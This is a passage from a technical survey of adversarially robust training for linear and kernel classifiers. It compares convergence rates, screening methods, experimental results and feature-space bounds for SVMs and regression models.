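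### Convergence rates

Ribeiro and colleagues compare several versions of their method with adversarial training by FGSM. In the table, R bounds the length of the gradients of the original loss, and the operation counts are for ℓ∞ perturbations. For ℓ2, the projection takes on the order of d operations instead of d log d.

| Method | Examples per step | Cost per step | Error after k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
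| Gradient descent with FGSM | All n | nd | R/√k |
| Projected gradient descent | All n | nd + d log d | L/k |
| Accelerated projected gradient descent | All n | nd + d log d | L/k² |
| Stochastic gradient descent with FGSM | 1 | d | R/√k |
| Projected stochastic gradient descent | 1 | d + d log d | (L + n)/√k |
| SAGA | 1 | d + d log d | (L + n)/k |

The accelerated version adds momentum by moving a little farther in the direction of the last step before computing the gradient. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 10⁻⁴ takes 100 steps at the rate 1/k², 10,000 at 1/k and 100 million at 1/√k. These rates assume that a finite minimizer exists, so the loss needs a penalty on the weights when the data are separable and the radius is small.

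Smoothing alone does not improve the convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent, because the random choice of example makes the gradient noisy even near the optimum. SAGA reduces this noise by storing the last gradient it computed for each example and correcting each new gradient with the average of the stored ones. For a linear classifier, SAGA needs to store only one number per example, since the gradient is always a multiple of (yᵢxᵢ, −a).

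When the objective is smooth, the full-gradient versions can also set the step size by line search, starting with a large step and halving it until the loss falls below a quadratic upper estimate. The line search relies on curvature, so it does not work with the FGSM objective, and it does not suit the stochastic versions either.

The constant R depends on the dimension d. For ℓ∞ perturbations, each gradient contains the term ρ·sign(w), whose length is up to ρ√d. The 1/√k rate therefore does not contradict the lower bound of Feng and Paudice, whose dataset for a budget of 65 steps has about 286 million small features.

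Projected gradient descent works well on the same dataset. The single example has squared length 5, so with ρ = a = 1 the curvature bound is L = 2.5 and the step size is 0.4. Each gradient step gives the small features tiny positive weights, and the projection then resets them to zero. Only the first weight grows, and after 65 steps the loss is about 0.08, compared with at least 0.31 for gradient descent with FGSM. The oscillation therefore comes from the way gradient descent treats the norm, not from the min-max problem.

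### MNIST and the wheat genome

In Ribeiro and colleagues' MNIST experiments with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, their smooth methods brought the training loss toward its minimum faster than FGSM did, both with full gradients and with one example at a time. SAGA's gap to the minimum shrank by a roughly constant factor per pass through the data, which is faster than the guaranteed 1/k rate.

The paper presents these results as curves, from which readers can rank the methods but can't determine a precise speed-up. The radius is also small compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same kind of image. The kinks become sharper as ρ grows, so a test at a larger radius would be more informative.

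A method that needs fewer iterations can still take longer. SAGA projects once per example, or 60,000 times per pass through MNIST, while the accelerated method projects once per pass. Each projection sorts the 784 weights, which takes roughly 7,500 comparisons, several times the arithmetic needed for one example's gradient. The software also runs projections in plain Python, although it computes gradients in fast compiled code. It does not use a GPU, and the data must fit in memory. Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless recommend SAGA when there are many training examples and the accelerated method otherwise.

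Their most striking timing result is for ℓ∞ regression, not classification. Their solver took under 5 minutes to fit a model predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic markers, while CVXPY had not converged after a day.

The regression solver works differently, because the smoothing above does not carry over to the squared loss. The worst-case squared error of an example is (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ρ‖w‖₁)², the square of a sum of absolute values. For nonnegative numbers a₁, …, a_T,

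(a₁ + … + a_T)² = min Σ aⱼ²/ηⱼ over positive η₁, …, η_T that add up to 1,

and the best choice is to make each ηⱼ proportional to aⱼ. For the numbers 3 and 1, η = (3/4, 1/4) gives 12 + 4 = 16, as it should. With η fixed, the training problem is a weighted ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution. The solver alternates between this regression and the formula for η, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero.

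A ridge regression with 504 examples requires solving only a 504 × 504 linear system, however many features there are. With 55,067 features, building that system takes about 14 billion multiplications, whereas factoring a matrix with one row per feature would take tens of trillions. For problems with many examples and many features, the solver can use conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear systems, instead of solving the system exactly. In one test, this version reached an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in 100 iterations, while plain gradient descent reached only 10⁻⁶ in 10,000.

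The speed advantage of Ribeiro and colleagues' solver depends on the baseline. For this problem, CVXPY called OSQP, a first-order solver, by default. When they switched it to MOSEK, the advantage was smaller. With 30,000 parameters, their solver took 41.9 seconds, MOSEK 100.3 and OSQP 164.6. With 1,000 parameters, the times were 1.1, 5.8 and 8.1 seconds.

Other researchers have used the regression method in place of a general-purpose solver (*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, 2026) and compared it with a saddle-point solver (*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, 2026).

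### Discarding examples before training ends

The hinge loss has its own kink at a margin of 1, so moving the norm into a constraint doesn't make the robust SVM smooth. But an example whose robust margin is above 1 at the optimum has a dual multiplier αᵢ of zero, so deleting it doesn't change the solution. With the logistic loss, every example influences the solution because the slope is never zero.

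The difficulty is to recognize these examples before the optimum is known. Nguyen and colleagues do this with the duality gap, the difference between the current primal objective P(w) and a dual objective D(α). The penalty ½‖w‖₂² makes P grow at least quadratically around the optimal weights w*:

P(w) ≥ P(w*) + ½‖w − w*‖₂².

Since D(α) is never above P(w*), the gap G = P(w) − D(α) is at least ½‖w − w*‖₂². The optimal weights therefore lie within a distance of

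r = √(2G)

of the current ones. Moving the weights by at most r changes w·xᵢ by at most r‖xᵢ‖₂ and ρᵢ‖w‖₂ by at most rρᵢ. This limits the robust margin at the optimum, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the current robust margin minus r(‖xᵢ‖₂ + ρᵢ) is above 1, then αᵢ = 0 and the program can delete the example.
- If yᵢw·xᵢ + r‖xᵢ‖₂ − ρᵢ max(0, ‖w‖₂ − r) is below 1, then αᵢ = C.
- Otherwise the example stays undecided until the gap is smaller.

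For example, take the inputs 2 and 6 with label +1 and −2 with label −1, a radius of 0.5, C = 1 and no offset. The optimal weight is 2/3. Suppose a solver has reached w = 0.68, with multipliers of 0.2 for the inputs 2 and −2 and 0 for the input 6. The primal objective is 0.2312 and the dual objective is 0.22, so G = 0.0112 and r is about 0.15. The input 6 has a robust margin of 3.74, which must be at least 2.77 at the optimum, so the solver can discard it. The input 2 has a robust margin of 1.02, which could be as low as 0.65 at the optimum, so the solver keeps it.

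An example with αᵢ = C cannot be deleted, because it contributes a positive loss at the optimum. Nguyen and colleagues keep all such examples in the final training problem. The program could instead merge them into one term, because their hinges are all active near the optimum. Their total loss there is k − w·Σyᵢxᵢ + ‖w‖₂Σρᵢ, where k is the number of merged examples, and the program can compute both sums in advance.

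The experiments compared the robust SVM with and without screening. Both versions used SCS through CVXPY on Google Colab. The reported running times are averages over 100 repetitions for each combination of four values of C, from 0.01 to 10, and four radii, from 0 to 0.05.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Share screened | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | 96.5–98.9% | 1.07–18.96 times |
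| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 89.3–99.8% | 1.54–9.85 times |

The method removes training examples and keeps every feature, although the paper's experimental section calls the screened items "features". On Breast Cancer, the undecided set shrank to between 6 and 20 examples.

The speed-up varies widely with C and ρ. Both datasets are small, and the baseline is a general-purpose solver. Each run also used the same ℓ2 radius for all examples. In that case, an ordinary SVM with a different C finds the same boundary, and fast software for it already exists. Screening is more useful when the radii differ between examples, a case that the theory covers but the experiments do not test.

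### One example at a time

Stochastic and incremental methods can also train SVMs that are robust in the Wasserstein sense, where the adversary moves probability mass and may flip labels at a price κ. If labels cannot flip, this is ordinary regularization and needs no special solver. Otherwise, with mᵢ = yᵢw·xᵢ, the problem is

minimize εt + (1/n) Σ max(1 − mᵢ, 1 + mᵢ − κt, 0) subject to ‖w‖∗ ≤ t.

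The first term in the maximum is the loss with the recorded label, and the second is the loss with the flipped label minus a penalty for the flip.

Li, Huang and So (2019), in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, solved the logistic version by fixing t, optimizing w and then adjusting t. They proved that the best t is at most 0.2785/ε, so the search range is finite. For fixed t, their splitting method has an error of order 1/k after k iterations, and the whole procedure was up to 800 times faster than an off-the-shelf solver. However, each new value of t requires another optimization over w. A golden-section search, which reduces the range to 0.618 of its length at each step, needs about 20 such optimizations to locate the best t to within a ten-thousandth of the original range.

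In 2020 Li and colleagues avoided this search for the SVM by updating w and t together. Their first algorithm takes a subgradient step on a small batch of examples, then projects the result onto the cone. Their second takes a proximal step on one example at a time, finding the point in the cone that exactly minimizes that example's loss plus a penalty on the distance from the current (w, t). The proximal step requires more computation but is less sensitive to the step size. For the ℓ2 cone, the solution splits into cases, some of which require finding a root of a fourth-degree equation.

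Without a squared penalty on w, both algorithms converge fast when the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm defines the constraint. The objective then rises at least in proportion to the distance from the optimum, so when the steps shrink by a constant factor per pass, the error shrinks in the same way. This property can fail for the ℓ2 norm because its cone is curved. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is 0.1t + |1 − w₁|, minimized subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ t, and the best weights are (1, 0). The weights (0.99, 0.14) are about 0.14 away but raise the objective by only 0.01.

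For the ℓ2 cone, the fast rate holds if some optimum lies strictly inside the cone. That can happen only if allowing for flipped labels keeps t above ‖w‖₂. If no optimum lies strictly inside, the proven rate is 1/√k.

The largest tests used a9a and ijcnn1, two public datasets. The baseline was the solver IPOPT, called through the MATLAB package YALMIP. The table gives times for the ℓ2 version without a squared penalty.

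| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Proximal method | YALMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1a | 1,605 | 123 | 5.5 s | 8.6 s |
| a9a | 32,561 | 123 | 13.1 s | 215.4 s |
| ijcnn1 | 49,990 | 22 | 20.6 s | 379.9 s |

For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions, a hybrid that starts with batches and finishes with proximal steps was 30 to 51 times faster than YALMIP on a9a, and more than 100 times faster with the squared penalty. The subgradient method alone had trouble reaching the desired accuracy in the ℓ2 case. The hybrid was also faster than the 2019 approach on four of the five smaller datasets, but the paper lists identical times for the two on the five largest, probably because of a copying error.

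These ratios probably overstate the advantage over a good cone solver. On a9a, 30 interior-point iterations with one shared cone need about 15 billion operations, or about 0.15 seconds of arithmetic at 100 billion operations per second. YALMIP took 215 seconds and stopped at an objective 0.8 percent higher than the proximal method's. The incremental methods have a clearer advantage when d is large, because one of their subgradient steps takes on the order of d operations, while an interior-point solver has to build and factor a d × d matrix.

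The same idea applies to the robust SVM with ℓ2 balls of different radii, a model that tuning C cannot reproduce. Its loss for one example, max(0, 1 − yᵢw·xᵢ + ρᵢt), is again piecewise linear in w and t. Whenever this loss is positive, a step adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ to w, subtracts ρᵢ times the same multiple from t, and projects onto the cone. The penalty ½‖w‖₂² changes the step only by shrinking w slightly.

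Ellipsoids of different shapes do not share a cone, so this projection no longer works. A subgradient step on the original loss is still possible and needs one product of a covariance matrix with w. For 10,000 images with dense covariances, a full pass takes about 6 billion multiplications, roughly 1/800 of the work of building the matrix for one interior-point iteration. However, the method again has to deal with the kinks in the loss, and each pass has to read every covariance matrix.

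## Which method classifies attacked inputs better in experiments?

For a two-class linear classifier, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose margin y(w·x + b) exceeds ρ‖w‖∗, so it can be computed without running an attack. Few published experiments compare robust optimization with adversarial training on linear classifiers, and differences in training settings can easily hide the difference between the methods.

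### Robust accuracy at every radius

With w = (3, −1), b = −1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm of w is 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing a margin in the table by 4 gives the radius at which an attack first reaches the boundary.

| Test input | Label | Margin | Margin divided by 4 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | +1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | Correct | Correct |
| (0.2, 0.4) | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Correct | Wrong |
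| (0.5, 0.8) | +1 | −0.3 | – | Wrong | Wrong |

Robust accuracy is two thirds for any radius below 0.2, one third from 0.2 up to 0.375, and zero for larger radii. One pass through the test set is therefore enough to compute robust accuracy at every radius. If attacked pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the exact ℓ∞ calculation uses the per-pixel limits described earlier.

Even on a linear model, rescaling the weights and bias can make an attack give a misleading result, though it doesn't affect the result of the exact formula. Multiplying w and b by 20 leaves the boundary and the robust accuracy unchanged, but raises the first input's margin to 30. At that margin, the slope of the logistic loss is about −10⁻¹³, which software rounds to zero if it computes the slope in single precision as a probability minus 1. FGSM then doesn't move the input, so the input is counted as correct at every radius.

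### Digits and photographs

Bertolace and colleagues compared five ways of training a linear classifier: ordinary training, adversarial training with FGSM, adversarial training with PGD, TRADES and their own margin-based method. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when perturbing an input changes the output. There were four tasks: telling 0 from 1 and 3 from 8 in MNIST, and airplanes from dogs and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Each task had 10,000 to 12,665 training images and about 2,000 test images. The researchers attacked the test images with FGSM.

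The accuracy curves show that ordinary training was highly vulnerable to attacks on the digits. For 0 and 1, FGSM training and the margin-based method both did very well, though FGSM training was slightly ahead under stronger attacks. For 3 and 8, the margin-based method was clearly better than the other robust methods. It also had the highest accuracy on airplanes and dogs, and beat ordinary training on cats and dogs, where the ordinary classifier was no better than chance even without an attack.

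All the margin-based classifiers in these experiments were trained by linear programming. The experiments do not test the paper's second-order cone program for kernel classifiers, so they are evidence about robust convex training in general, not about SOCPs.

### Random noise gives a different ranking

The paper's table of results lists the estimated probability that a random perturbation leaves an image correctly classified, rather than how well each method classifies attacked inputs. It covers only ordinary and margin-based training. The values below are percentages averaged over the test images.

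| Task | Training | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | Ordinary | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| 0/1 | Margin-based | 99.91 | 99.85 | 99.19 | 99.52 |
| 3/8 | Ordinary | 96.74 | 96.70 | 96.67 | 96.64 |
| 3/8 | Margin-based | 95.96 | 92.05 | 85.61 | 85.99 |
| Airplane/dog | Ordinary | 68.73 | 68.73 | 68.72 | 68.69 |
| Airplane/dog | Margin-based | 83.01 | 79.00 | 76.86 | 71.58 |
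| Cat/dog | Ordinary | 51.70 | 51.72 | 51.74 | 51.74 |
| Cat/dog | Margin-based | 61.21 | 58.13 | 57.07 | 56.21 |

On the digits 3 and 8, the methods rank in the opposite order under noise and under attack. With noise of radius 0.20, ordinary training is almost 11 points ahead, although FGSM easily fools the same kind of classifier. A high score in this table therefore does not show that a classifier resists attacks.

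The scores for ordinary training are close to plain test accuracy and hardly change as the radius quadruples. Their spread suggests that noise almost never changes the predicted label. If every airplane or dog image scored either 0 or 100, an average of 68.73 would imply a standard deviation of 46.4, which is close to the reported 46.2.

Noise hurts the margin-based classifiers more, possibly because their weights are sparse. With k nonzero weights of equal size, a worst-case perturbation changes w·x by √(3k) times the standard deviation of the change caused by uniform noise. That factor is about 48 for 784 weights and 5.5 for ten. Sparse weights can therefore make a classifier more resistant to ℓ∞ attacks and less resistant to noise. The table doesn't report the weights, so it can't confirm this explanation.

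### What the linear program minimizes

Bertolace and colleagues append a constant feature to each input, so that the offset b becomes one of the weights, and solve

minimize (1/n) Σ max(0, 2 − yᵢw·xᵢ/ρ) subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1.

To compare this with the exact robust hinge loss, let v = w/ρ, which has the same decision boundary. The two losses for one example are then

- linear program: max(0, 2 − yv·x)
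- exact robust hinge loss: max(0, 1 − yv·x + ρ‖v‖₁).

Since ρ‖v‖₁ = ‖w‖₁ is at most 1, the first loss is never below the second. They are equal when ‖w‖₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.1 and yw·x = 0.15, for instance, the linear program's loss is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The exact loss is also 0.5 if ‖w‖₁ = 1, but only 0.1 if ‖w‖₁ = 0.6. (This treats the constant feature as if an attacker could change it too. If only the pixels can change, a nonzero offset makes the bound slightly loose even at ‖w‖₁ = 1.)

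A second change of scale, u = w/(2ρ), turns the problem into

minimize (2/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢu·xᵢ) subject to ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1/(2ρ).

This is an ordinary SVM with a limit on the ℓ1 norm of its weights. The radius ρ only sets this limit, which is 10 for ρ = 0.05 and 2.5 for ρ = 0.20. If the best unrestricted weights already satisfy the limit, the radius has no effect on the boundary.

By the scaling argument in the section on regularization, the exact robust hinge loss also leads to an ordinary ℓ1 SVM, but the limit on the ℓ1 norm can differ. If its solution v has s = ρ‖v‖₁, the matching limit is s/((1 + s)ρ), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/ρ. The linear program fixes the limit at 1/(2ρ), the value for s = 1, whereas s depends on the data under the exact loss. A well-tuned ℓ1 SVM can find any boundary that either method finds, so it is an essential baseline, but the study did not include one.

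The paper also proves an upper bound on the robust error rate for new data. For the digits 3 and 8 at ρ = 0.1, the largest term added to the training loss is 2/(ρ√n), or about 0.18. However, the proof uses an inequality that holds for the Euclidean norm but not for ℓ∞. The standard bound, given in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, has an extra factor of √(2 ln 2d), which is about 3.8 here. This raises the term to 0.70, which is too large to be useful. Exact evaluation on the 1,984 test images is far more informative, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points at a robust accuracy of 90 percent.

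### Why accuracies differ when the objectives agree

FGSM training on a linear classifier minimizes the exact worst-case loss, and the linear program minimizes a close upper bound on a similar loss. A large gap in accuracy must therefore come from other differences between the two procedures.

Stopping FGSM and PGD training too early is a likely cause. Both ran for 10 passes with batches of 100 images, which is only 1,000 to 1,270 updates, while the linear program was solved to optimality. After so few updates, the weights can still be far from their final direction. The slow convergence rate of Feng and Paudice illustrates this for full-gradient training on separable data. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the baselines needed more training. On airplanes and dogs, ordinary training scored 14 points below the margin-based method under mild noise that hardly affected the ordinary classifier.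 Regularization may account for part of this difference, but incomplete training could too.

The choice of norm can matter as much. The linear program limits ‖w‖₁, whereas gradient descent without a penalty favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* isolated this effect by training linear models on the same worst-case loss, computed exactly, with different algorithms. These included gradient descent and coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step and favours a small ℓ1 norm. The ℓ∞ radius was small enough for some linear classifier to label the whole training set robustly.

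On synthetic data with 512 active features, the two algorithms generalized about equally well without perturbations. With robust training on few examples, coordinate descent's generalization gap (robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy) was more than 20 percentage points smaller than the other algorithm's. A theoretical reason for such differences is that, when the true classifier and the inputs each have k nonzero entries out of d, the robustness term in the error bound grows like ρk for an ℓ1 limit and like ρ√(kd) for an ℓ2 limit. For k = 4 and d = 512, these are 4ρ and about 45ρ.

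An ℓ1 limit isn't always better. In some experiments, coordinate descent had no advantage when the true classifier used many features but each input had few nonzero entries. The difference also disappears as the radius approaches the largest radius at which the training data remain separable, because every algorithm then reaches the same classifier.

The choice of optimizer can make a classifier robust even without adversarial training. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) considers ordinary training of classifiers without an offset on separable data. In this setting, coordinate descent converges to the direction that withstands the largest ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient descent does the same for ℓ2 perturbations, and sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, does so for ℓ1. The result of a comparison with ordinary training therefore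 depends on which optimizer the researchers used.

The loss function also matters, but less. A thousand examples with a robust margin of 3 add nothing to the hinge loss but about 49 to the logistic loss. One example with a robust margin of −3 adds 4 to the hinge loss and 3.05 to the logistic loss. Training with the logistic loss may therefore produce a few more errors in exchange for larger margins on examples that are already safe. TRADES minimizes yet another objective, so its accuracy would differ from that of FGSM training even if both converged.

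PGD training may use too few steps, or steps too short, to reach the edge of the perturbation ball. Otherwise, on a linear classifier its perturbations match those of FGSM, so any consistent gap between the two is a sign of poor settings or randomness rather than of a better method.

### Other comparisons and larger benchmarks

Ribeiro and colleagues provide a cleaner test under attack, but for regression rather than classification. They compared adversarially trained linear models with the Lasso on seven datasets, perturbing each test input by up to 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the output that a model explains. A negative R² means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

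| Dataset | Adversarial training | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training did better than the Lasso on every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.55. But the researchers chose the Lasso's penalty by cross-validation on unperturbed data, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

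The largest studies of robust SVMs use unattacked test data. In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared robust and ordinary versions of SVMs, logistic regression and decision trees on 75 public datasets. On most datasets, the robust versions were more accurate than versions trained without regularization. On difficult, high-dimensional problems, the average gain was 5.3 percent for SVMs, 4.0 percent for logistic regression and 1.3 percent for trees. For SVMs, this is good evidence that robust training limits overfitting, but ordinary regularization does too and may explain much of the gain.

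*Stable Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov, 2022) used robust optimization to keep models from changing much when their training data change slightly. Its experiments covered 30 datasets, with between 100 and 10,000 observations and features. A model that is stable in this sense can still have inputs close to its boundary, where a small perturbation changes the label. *A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* was designed for measurement errors, so it wasn't aimed at attacks either.

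### A fair test

A convincing comparison of robust SVMs with adversarial training on linear classifiers would be inexpensive to run:

1. **Fix the perturbations.** Choose the norm, the radii and the valid pixel range before training, and use them for every method.
2. **Include ordinary SVMs.** Train them with ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties over a range of strengths, since one of them may find the same boundary as the robust method.
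3. **Tune every method for the same goal.** Give each one a similar number of settings to try, and select by exact robust accuracy on validation data.
4. **Check convergence.** Have a convex solver compute the minimum of the adversarial training loss, including any penalty. If the training loop ends well above that minimum, train longer before comparing accuracies.
5. **Evaluate exactly.** Report accuracy on original inputs and the full curve of robust accuracy against radius. Report random noise separately.
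6. **Repeat and pair the results.** Use several random seeds and data splits, and compare the methods image by image.

Comparing two classifiers image by image makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,984 test images, and the first is right on 40 of those. Its accuracy is 1 percentage point higher, which is within the margin of error of either accuracy alone. But if the two were equally good, the 60 images would split this unevenly only about 1 percent of the time.

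Classifiers that are not linear in the input usually lack an exact formula, so the fifth step requires attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They also ran SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs, to check whether uninformative gradients had made AutoPGD fail. To compare models on individual images, they took 388 images that every model classified correctly and searched by bisection for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded.

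## What happens when the classifier uses a kernel?

The formula for the robust margin relies on the score w·x + b changing at the same rate everywhere. A kernel classifier can have a curved boundary, so its score changes at different rates in different places, and no general formula gives its worst case over a ball. Cone programs can give an upper bound on how much a perturbation can reduce the margin, and gradient attacks give a lower bound.

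### Linear in the features, curved in the inputs

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where the feature map φ turns each input into a vector in a feature space. For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel (x·x′)² corresponds to φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). This φ maps the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 into a plane, so a linear classifier in the feature space can separate the inside of the circle from the outside.

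A kernel classifier is linear in the feature space:

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, with w = Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ).

Because w is a combination of training examples, f(x) equals Σ cᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, and ‖w‖² equals Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs. Training therefore needs only kernel values and never φ itself, which may have infinitely many entries.

The Gaussian kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²)), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Since k(x, x) = 1, every φ(x) has length 1 and lies on the unit sphere. As x + δ moves within the ball around x, φ(x + δ) moves over a curved patch of this sphere. The dual-norm argument doesn't apply here because φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is not linear in δ.

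Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* that robust training is still a convex problem. For any fixed δ, f(x + δ) is linear in w and b, so the earlier argument for convexity still applies. Computing the worst-case loss is the hard part. With a Gaussian kernel, f is a sum of positive and negative bumps centred on the training examples and may have many local minima inside a ball.

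### A ball around the patch

Kernel values are enough to measure how far a perturbation moves an input in the feature space. For the Gaussian kernel,

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This distance grows with ‖δ‖₂, so an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around x always maps into a feature-space ball of radius

r = √(2 − 2exp(−ρ²/(2σ²))).

For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, r is about 0.485. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a move of length r lowers the score by at most r‖w‖, so

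min yf(x + δ) ≥ yf(x) − r‖w‖.

This looks like the linear formula with r in place of ρ, but it is now an inequality. Using it in the SVM gives a cone program:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) − rt ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and ‖w‖ ≤ t.

The norm ‖w‖ equals ‖K^(1/2)c‖₂, where c is the vector of coefficients and K is the n × n matrix of kernel values, so all examples share one second-order cone. The program minimizes an upper bound on the true worst-case objective. It is also much larger than the program for a linear classifier, because for 60,000 images K has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 29 GB.

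The bound stops being useful at large radii. Since φ(x) has length 1, the score of a classifier without an offset never exceeds ‖w‖, so the bound cannot certify any input once r reaches 1. This happens at ρ = σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains perturbations of ℓ2 length ε√d, so for 784 pixels and σ = 2 the limit is an ℓ∞ radius of about 21/255.

### Between the bound and the attack

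The simplest Gaussian classifier has w = φ(x), σ = 1 and no offset. Its score is 1 at x and falls with distance from it. If x has label +1 and can move by up to 0.5, its lowest score is exp(−0.125), or 0.882, at the edge of the ball. The cone program uses a worst-case score of 1 − 0.485 = 0.515. This overstates the drop by a factor of four, and the factor rises to 20 at a radius of 0.1.

FGSM makes the opposite mistake. At the top of the bump the gradient is zero, so the attack doesn't move the input at all.

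| Method | Lowest score within 0.5 of x |
|---|---|
| Feature-space ball | 0.515 |
| Exact | 0.882 |
| FGSM | 1 |

PGD with a random start would find the edge here, but with many bumps it can stop at a poor local minimum. In general, true robust accuracy lies between the share of inputs that the bound certifies and the share still classified correctly after the attack.

The bound is looser for some classifiers than for others. Let z be a point 0.5 away from x, and let w = φ(x) − φ(z). The score falls by 0.235, from 0.118 at x to −0.118 at z. Since ‖w‖ is 0.485, the bound r‖w‖ is also 0.235, so the bound is exact for this classifier. This means that no smaller ball around φ(x) would be safe for every classifier.

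### The disputed theorem

Xu and colleagues proved that robustness in the feature space implies robustness in the input space, provided that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the feature space. Some kernels don't meet this condition. For example, if k(x, x′) is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, any nonzero perturbation moves φ(x) by √2.

In an appendix, they made a stronger claim about kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs and decrease as that distance grows. For these kernels, they claimed, the maximum of w·φ(x + δ) over the input ball equals the maximum of w·(φ(x) + v) over all feature-space moves v of length at most r, which would make the cone program exact.

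Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, disproved this with the single-bump classifier w = φ(x). Its highest score over the input ball is 1, reached at x, but its highest score over the feature-space ball is 1 + r, reached at (1 + r)φ(x). No input maps to that point, because every input maps to a vector of length 1, so the equality fails for every positive radius.

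The original proof assumed that the images of single inputs come arbitrarily close to every vector in the feature space, but only weighted sums of images do. Half of the theorem still holds. The maximum over the input ball is never greater than the maximum over the feature-space ball, and the cone program relies on this bound. The error does not affect the paper's other results, because none of them uses this theorem.

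### Radii for other kernels

*A novel robust optimization model for nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (Maggioni and Spinelli, 2025) derives feature-space radii for polynomial and Gaussian kernels. In the table, R is the largest ℓ2 length of any perturbation in the input ball, which is ρ for ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls and ρ√d for ℓ∞ balls.

| Kernel | k(x, x′) | Feature-space radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²)) | √(2 − 2exp(−R²/(2σ²))) |
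| Polynomial of degree q | (x·x′)^q | (‖x‖₂ + R)^q − ‖x‖₂^q |
| Quadratic with a constant | (a + x·x′)² | √([(‖x‖₂ + R)² − ‖x‖₂²]² + 2aR²) |

For polynomial kernels of degree 2 or more, the radius depends on the input. With the kernel (x·x′)² and R = 0.5, the radius is 1.25 for an input of length 1 and 2.25 for an input of length 2.

Their training problem penalizes the coefficients cⱼ instead of ‖w‖, and it replaces ‖w‖ in the margin constraints with the larger quantity Σ|cⱼ|√k(xⱼ, xⱼ). The problem is a linear program if the penalty is Σ|cⱼ| and an SOCP if the penalty is Σcⱼ², so the cone comes from the penalty rather than from the uncertainty set. The constraints are stricter than necessary because the proof substitutes a bound for the exact worst case, although the paper calls this problem equivalent to the original robust one. For w = φ(x) − φ(z) above, the constraints would subtract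 0.97 from the margin instead of the exact 0.235.

The experiments used the linear program on 12 public datasets with 68 to 1,055 records. Each test ran on 96 random splits, with three quarters of the records used for training. For every dataset, at least one of the robust versions (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) had a lower average test error than the non-robust version. The table shows results for five of the datasets with nonlinear kernels, along with results for the SVM from the Python library scikit-learn with its own best kernel.

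| Dataset | Records | Non-robust error | Best robust error | scikit-learn error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68 | 20.47% | 19.12% | 19.48% |
| Dermatology | 358 | 1.64% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| Breast Cancer Diagnostic | 569 | 3.02% | 2.39% | 2.78% |
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | 20.72% | 20.55% | 21.65% |
| Qsar Biodegradation | 1,055 | 12.88% | 11.78% | 12.57% |

These results measure accuracy on unperturbed records, not resistance to attacks. The best kernel was linear for five of the 12 datasets. The comparison favours the robust model because it uses the best of that model's three versions. The researchers also chose the penalty strength by training error, which favours weak regularization, so the robust term may have helped mainly by adding regularization. The largest relative improvement was on Dermatology, where an ordinary SVM from scikit-learn did better than the robust model.

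On the Breast Cancer Diagnostic dataset, the classifier labelled every malignant tumour as benign when the input radius exceeded about a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any feature.

### Training with feature-space perturbations

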